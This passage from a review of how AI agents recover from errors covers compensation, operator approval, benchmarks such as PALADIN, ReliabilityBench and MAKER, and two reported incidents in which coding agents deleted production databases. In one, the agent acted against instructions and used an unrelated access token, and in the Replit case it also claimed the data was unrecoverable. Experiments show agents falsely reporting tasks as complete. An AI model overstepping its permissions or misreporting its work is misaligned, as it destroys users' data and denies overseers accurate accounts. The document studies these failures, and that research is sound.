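Compensation rarely restores the original situation. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer had paid twice until then. If someone else has booked a customer's old seat, the agent cannot get it back. A refund request can also time out, but repeating it is harmless in LIMBO because the billing service rejects a second refund of the same charge.

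Someone also has to know that an action needs compensating. In 90% of the main experiment's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. A harness that logs every outgoing request can find duplicates without relying on the agent's report.

### Asking a person first

In LIMBO, agents could ask a simulated operator, who knew which writes had gone through and replied after 15 minutes. After faults on a social media platform that offered no way to list earlier posts, the six strongest models asked the operator in 87% of runs and caused duplicates in 13%. When they could check for themselves, they caused duplicates in about 30% of runs because they trusted a list that did not show queued requests.

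A safety feature can discourage agents from asking the operator. In one condition, the model received a notice that Li's harness would verify before any identical retry. With this notice, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of runs instead of 12% after a request got stuck in the queue, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

Approval takes people's time. If an airline's agents handle 1,000 flight changes a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, someone spends more than eight hours a day approving them. That is a reason to ask for approval only before irreversible steps. Approval also helps only if the person sees the wrong detail, which the airline's customer did not.

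### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent on the software development platform Replit. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his production database, which held the application's live data, despite instructions not to change anything without permission. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable on X and said the company would separate development and production databases.

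Recovery depended on a saved copy that included the database, and on Lemkin's decision to test the agent's claim that the data was unrecoverable. Such a claim is unverified until someone tries the restore.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes the founder, Jer Crane. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had trouble with a login during a routine task and decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. A single call deleted the volume in nine seconds, with no request for confirmation.

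According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the call deleted them too. In his post, which Readwise reproduces, he wrote that the most recent backup he could still recover was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he still did not know whether Railway could restore the data. He later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

Railway says it keeps off-site disaster backups for all customers, whether or not they set up their own. Unlike Crane, it says the deletion made PocketOS's backups "look unavailable" rather than destroying them. In either account, PocketOS got its data back because Railway still had copies that the agent's call had not destroyed. Restoring the agent or its sandbox would not have recovered the data.

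Before the PocketOS incident, Railway let customers undo a deletion made in its dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee told another customer that such a deletion was permanent. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions requested by programs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. This is a form of staged release on the provider's side, and it protects customers whatever agent or harness they use. The drawback is that deleted data takes up storage for two more days.

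Backups do not always restore all the lost data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. The backups restored only part of the data.

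## Do recovery methods reduce cascading failures?

PocketOS's backups repaired the damage after the agent had stopped. A recovery method that works during a run should also keep an early error from causing later steps to fail. Most experiments record only how many tasks the agents complete, so it is hard to tell whether existing methods do this.

### What a convincing test needs

Suppose two versions of the airline's agent both record the customer's travel date as 8 July instead of 7 August at step 3, but both eventually leave her with the correct ticket. The first rereads her message at step 4 and corrects the date before it searches. The second notices the error after step 9, when it has already cancelled her old seat and charged her card, so it has to arrange a refund and a new booking. A benchmark that checks only the final ticket scores both versions equally, even though the error affected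 six later steps in the second run and none in the first.

A test that could tell them apart needs five things:

- A known error at a known step. Otherwise someone has to judge from the finished run where the trouble began, which even strong models do badly.
- Runs of the same agent on the same task without the error. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a different result after a fault may have nothing to do with the fault.
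- The same budget for every method, since a method that makes more model calls gets more chances to succeed.
- A count of false alarms, including correct steps that a needless repair spoils.
- A count of the later steps that the error reaches.

It is hard to measure how many later steps an error affects. A later step should count if it uses the wrong value or a conclusion drawn from it. Counting every step that differs from a fault-free run would overstate the spread, because agents vary from run to run even without faults. Kraishan's scoring includes some cruder measures, such as the share of fields in the final state that match a fault-free run and the number of extra steps after a fault. In up to 22.2% of runs, agents called the same tool three or more times in a row after a fault. That suggests wasted effort, but it doesn't show whether those calls built on the error.

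A higher task score does not necessarily mean better error recovery, even when researchers inject the errors themselves. On customer-service tasks with tool failures, the training in *Agent-Reflex* raised a small model's score from about 14.1% to 38.5%. If failures had lowered the trained model's score by the same proportion as the original model's, it would still have scored about 33.5%. So only about 5 of the 24 points gained reflect better tolerance of failures, and the rest reflect improvement at the tasks themselves.

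### Training on injected tool errors

One of the largest reported gains comes from *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025), which trained agents on runs with broken tools. The researchers took tasks from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use problems, cut off each faulty run at its first failure, and had GPT-5 write a recovery from there. In these recoveries, the agent might retry the call, correct it, switch to another tool, or stop and explain the problem. About a fifth of the roughly 50,000 training examples were runs without failures.

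When a tool fails while the trained agent is working, the system also finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applies the recovery action listed for it. For example, the action for "503 Service Unavailable" is to wait and try again.

In the main test, a simulator injects one labeled failure at a set turn. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B, in percent. The task scores also include some tasks without a failure.

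| Agent | Failures recovered | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 23.8 | 23.6 |
| Trained on successful runs only | 32.8 | 57.4 |
| Trained to correct single tool calls | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| Second model flags errors, and the agent picks from a list of recovery actions | 76.3 | 72.8 |
| PALADIN | 89.7 | 78.4 |

The abstract reports a rise in the share of tasks completed from 23.75% to 89.86%, slightly more than the table's 89.68%. The untrained model is a weak baseline. Training on successful runs that contained no recoveries more than doubled its completion rate, so much of its trouble was evidently with using tools at all.

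The agent that only had the list of recovery actions is a more informative comparison, since the list accounts for about 53 of the 66 points that PALADIN gained over the untrained model. When Vuddanti and colleagues removed the lookup of stored failures from PALADIN, recovery fell to 61.4%, below the agent that only had the list. This also happened with the other three models they tested. Similarly, most of the benefit of Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor for tool results came from naming the tools the agent could use next.

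The test errors also closely resembled the training errors. Both came from the same seven-part classification of tool failures, and some of the test failures came from the researchers' own dataset. The researchers built a separate test with errors that were not among the stored failures, but the paper's text reports the same recovery rates for this test as the main table, so they add no independent evidence. GPT-5 also wrote the training recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results against a list of expected recovery actions, so a model that had learned GPT-5's way of recovering may have had an advantage.

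One measure, the rate of false success claims after failures, does bear on cascades because such a claim can hide an error from everyone who might have corrected it. The rate was 71% for the untrained model and 17% for PALADIN. But the tasks were too short to show much spreading, since a failure had almost no later steps to affect. They averaged about two steps for the untrained model and three for PALADIN, based on the paper's efficiency score, which is one divided by the average number of steps.

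### Faults at random calls

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested recovery without any special training. The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and a program checks the final state. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each attempted the tasks with ReAct, an ordinary agent setup, and with Reflexion, which adds written reflection on failures. Half of the runs in the main test had no faults, and in the other half each tool call had a 15% to 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, a rate limit or an incomplete response. The instructions had three versions, ranging from the original wording to one with paraphrases and irrelevant details. Including extra tests of single fault types, there were 1,280 runs.

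| | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Faults encountered | 47 | 52 |
| Faults recovered | 38 (80.9%) | 35 (67.3%) |
| Extra tool calls per fault | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Reflexion used more calls and recovered less often, so reflection seems to have been a poor use of the budget here, but with so few faults the difference in recovery could be due to chance.

Gupta also reports that faults lowered ReAct's success by 7.5 points and Reflexion's by 10, and suggests that reflection may amplify the effect of faults. But a table in the paper lists the same drops as the effect of rewording the instructions, so it isn't clear how much damage the faults did. They can't have done much when the instructions had their original wording, because ReAct with Gemini then completed 78 of its 80 runs (97.5%), even though half of the 80 were exposed to faults. That left almost no room for a recovery method to improve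 the results. Any agent that simply retried would have overcome most of these faults, and the tasks needed only two to five tool calls on average.

### Recovery or another attempt?

A recovery method costs model calls that could pay for a fresh attempt instead. For the 50-step agent with a 2% error rate, a check after every step without false alarms raised the chance of success from 36% to 59%. If each check costs as much as a step, the task takes about 100 calls. Now suppose that the agent has no checks but starts over once if it fails. Its chance of success is

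1 − (1 − 0.36)² ≈ 60%

and it needs only 82 calls on average. On a 200-step task, both methods take about 400 calls, but the checks give a 12% chance of success and the restart less than 4%. Correcting errors along the way therefore becomes more valuable as tasks get longer. Restarting also requires a reliable test of the final result and a way to undo the first attempt, which the airline's agent doesn't have once it has charged a card.

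Mazaheri compared REPoT, his method of keeping the valid part of a plan, with a plain retry that used about the same number of calls. The retry did as well or better with three of the four main model configurations. REPoT's advantage over the retry tended to be larger where failed plans had a longer valid beginning. He therefore proposes writing a new plan if less than 15% of the old one is valid and repairing the old plan otherwise. In preliminary tests, this rule brought REPoT closer to the plain retry on the weaker open models. A further test on 378 block-stacking problems showed gains of 1 to 11 points over a single plan, but it didn't include a plain retry, so some or all of the gain may come from the second attempt.

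The same experiments also tested voting among eight complete plans. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, voting solved 96.6% of the puzzles, while REPoT solved 87.7%. With GPT-5.4 mini and reasoning, voting solved only 37.5%, while REPoT solved 96.9%. However, the plans in the vote were written in prose, while REPoT's came from programs. Compared with a single plan in the same format, voting added 14 percentage points for Gemini and 26 for GPT-5.4 mini, while REPoT added 6 and 11. With GPT-5.4 mini, voting had much more room to improve than REPoT, since a single prose plan solved only 11.6% of the puzzles. Voting also used eight calls per puzzle with both models, far more than REPoT.

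AgentRewind, which restores files and context together, outperformed restarting, but Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps or tokens, so they did not compare the two methods at equal budgets. More steps don't guarantee success, however. Among the seven models they ran without rollback, GPT-5.4 had the shortest runs, averaging about 50 recorded events, and completed 62% of the tasks, while Kimi K2.5 averaged 312 events and completed 28%.

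SCoRe, the training method for self-correction, beat voting at equal budget, but it corrected single answers to math problems, so there were no later steps for an error to affect.

### Voting at every step

Voting can also take place before each step, so that a wrong answer never reaches the next one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that does this. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle has three pegs, and the player moves one disk at a time without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575. The system works as follows:

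1. It divides the task into single moves and makes a separate request to the model for each.
2. The request contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but nothing else from the run.
3. The model returns the next move and the position that results.
4. The system discards any answer that is very long or in the wrong format, because such answers are more likely to be wrong.
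5. It keeps requesting answers until one of them leads every other by k votes, then passes the winning position on to the next request.

Let p be the probability that a single answer is right. If all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins a step with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

and the chance of completing s steps without an error is this number to the power s. The table shows what the million-step puzzle requires for at least a 95% chance of success.

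| Error rate of a single answer | Lead required (k) | Average answers per step | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | 99% |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 98% |

Without voting, even the 0.1% error rate would make success practically impossible. With voting, the lead an answer needs to win grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. At a 1% error rate, a task 100 times longer needs a lead about one vote larger. The total cost of a task with s steps therefore grows in proportion to s ln s, slightly faster than the number of steps.

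The steps have to be small for this to work. If each request covers m steps, all m have to be right before the answer counts as a correct vote, and two answers agree only if they match at every step. The cost is approximately

c × s × k / (p^(m − 1) × (2p − 1))

where c is the cost of one answer for one step. At a 1% error rate, requests that cover 100 steps make the task about 2.7 times as expensive as requests for single steps. Requests that cover 1,000 steps make it about 23,000 times as expensive.

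Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning phase, and required a lead of three votes. The system completed all the moves without an error. They chose the model by estimating the total cost for several models on a sample of steps, and its estimated cost was well below that of the other commercial models. Stronger reasoning models would have cost more even if they had made no errors, because the task takes over a million calls.

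The formula assumes that wrong answers are independent, which was mostly true. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full task, however, some steps were much harder for the model than others, and one took 18 rounds of votes. Discarding long and badly formatted answers helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

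Voting across repeated samples lowers accuracy when the model is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a customer writes "7/8" to mean 7 August, and the model reads it as 8 July in 70% of samples and as 7 August in 30%. If sampling continues until one date leads by three votes, the right date wins only 7% of the time. Every sample uses the same ambiguous message, so sampling again adds no information about what the customer meant.

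The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. The prompt supplies a strategy that determines every move, each step has exactly one right answer, and the current position contains all the information needed for the next request. Researchers could therefore measure the error rate in advance on a sample of steps. When changing a flight, an agent may not know how many steps remain, and two equally good messages to the customer won't match word for word. The agent could still use voting to choose a date or payment, then act only once. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version of the method that divides the task into steps on its own.

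MAKER is good evidence that a system can stop errors from spreading if it removes them before the next step begins. It doesn't show that a system can recover from an error that gets through. After such an error, the next request would include the wrong position as if it were correct, with no record of how it arose.

### Several agents on one task

Agents in a team might catch each other's mistakes or pass them on. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. It tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks covering finance, web research, office work, planning, software bugs and command-line tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total token budget, so the agents in a team had to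 split the tokens that a single agent could use alone.

Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their results without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralized team, the agents debate each other. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct exchanges between agents.

| Arrangement | Average success | Error amplification in the traces | Failure rate relative to one agent |
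|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The 17.2 estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. It doesn't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. The last column, derived from the average success rates, shows a much smaller effect. Kim and colleagues put the increase in task failures at a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model of success, trace-level amplification had no significant effect once they accounted for other team features, such as efficiency.

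The figure for independent agents can't reflect errors that pass from one agent to another either, because these agents never see each other's work. Their mistakes go unchecked into the combined result. The paper's results for teams that do communicate are mixed. Amplification in the traces was well above 1, yet teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. Centralized teams left out relevant information less often than a single agent (8.3% of cases, against 15.8% to 25.2%). Hybrid teams had more accumulated numerical errors than a single agent, and 12.4% of their cases involved a misunderstanding or conflict between agents.

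The task affected performance far more than how the team was organized. Centralized teams raised the average finance score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research filings, news and operations in parallel. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each move depends on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Averaged over all benchmarks and teams, using a team changed performance by −0.3%. Teams also tended to help less on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

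The equal budgets make this a better comparison than most, but nobody injected a known error and tracked it from agent to agent. A centralized team may do better on finance because the orchestrator catches mistakes or because the work is easy to divide, and the final scores don't show which.

### How the experiments compare

The table applies the five requirements to the main experiments in this section, along with Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor.

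| Experiment | Known error and step | Fault-free comparison | Equal budget | False alarms | Later steps reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vuddanti and colleagues: recovery training | Yes | Some fault-free tasks, not scored separately | No | No | No, but counts false claims of success |
| Gupta: reflection | Faults at random calls | Yes | No | No | No, but counts extra calls |
| Mazaheri: repair of plans | In one of two main tests | No | Yes, against a retry | The simulator makes none | No |
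| Zhuang and colleagues: rollback | No | No | No | No | No, but scores partial progress |
| Meyerson and colleagues: voting | No, but the right move is known | Not applicable | No | No | No error got through |
| Kim and colleagues: teams of agents | No | No | Yes | No | Only an estimate from traces |
| Kraishan: instruction to check results | Yes | Yes | Same limit on tool calls | Yes | No, but counts repeated calls |
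| Panthi and Abdelfattah: monitor | Yes | Yes | Nearly, at 7% extra cost | Yes | No |

In the two experiments that meet the most requirements, Kraishan's instruction to check every tool result had almost no effect, while the monitor more than doubled success on tasks with a blocking fault. The monitor may have helped more because it gave the agent an outside signal and a list of other tools. But neither experiment traced the steps that followed a fault, so the monitor's gain could come from repairs late in the run rather than from stopping errors early.

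The injected errors are also mostly tool faults. An agent's own wrong belief, such as the date 8 July, may be harder to correct because the agent's later reasoning rests on it. *CUA-Recovery* comes closer to testing this, because its agents took over runs at set distances after a real planning or perception mistake. It measured whether the agents noticed the mistake and how much of the task they completed, but not how many further steps relied on the mistake.

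The tests of recovery training and reflection also used tasks of only a few steps, so errors had little room to spread. The engineering tasks used for AgentRewind are long enough, but their errors arose naturally, not at steps chosen in advance. Since AgentRewind saves a checkpoint before every model call, researchers could restore one, insert a wrong value and let each strategy continue with the same number of tokens. They could measure normal variation with otherwise identical runs that omit the wrong value, and see how far the value spread by searching for it in later plans, files and tool calls.
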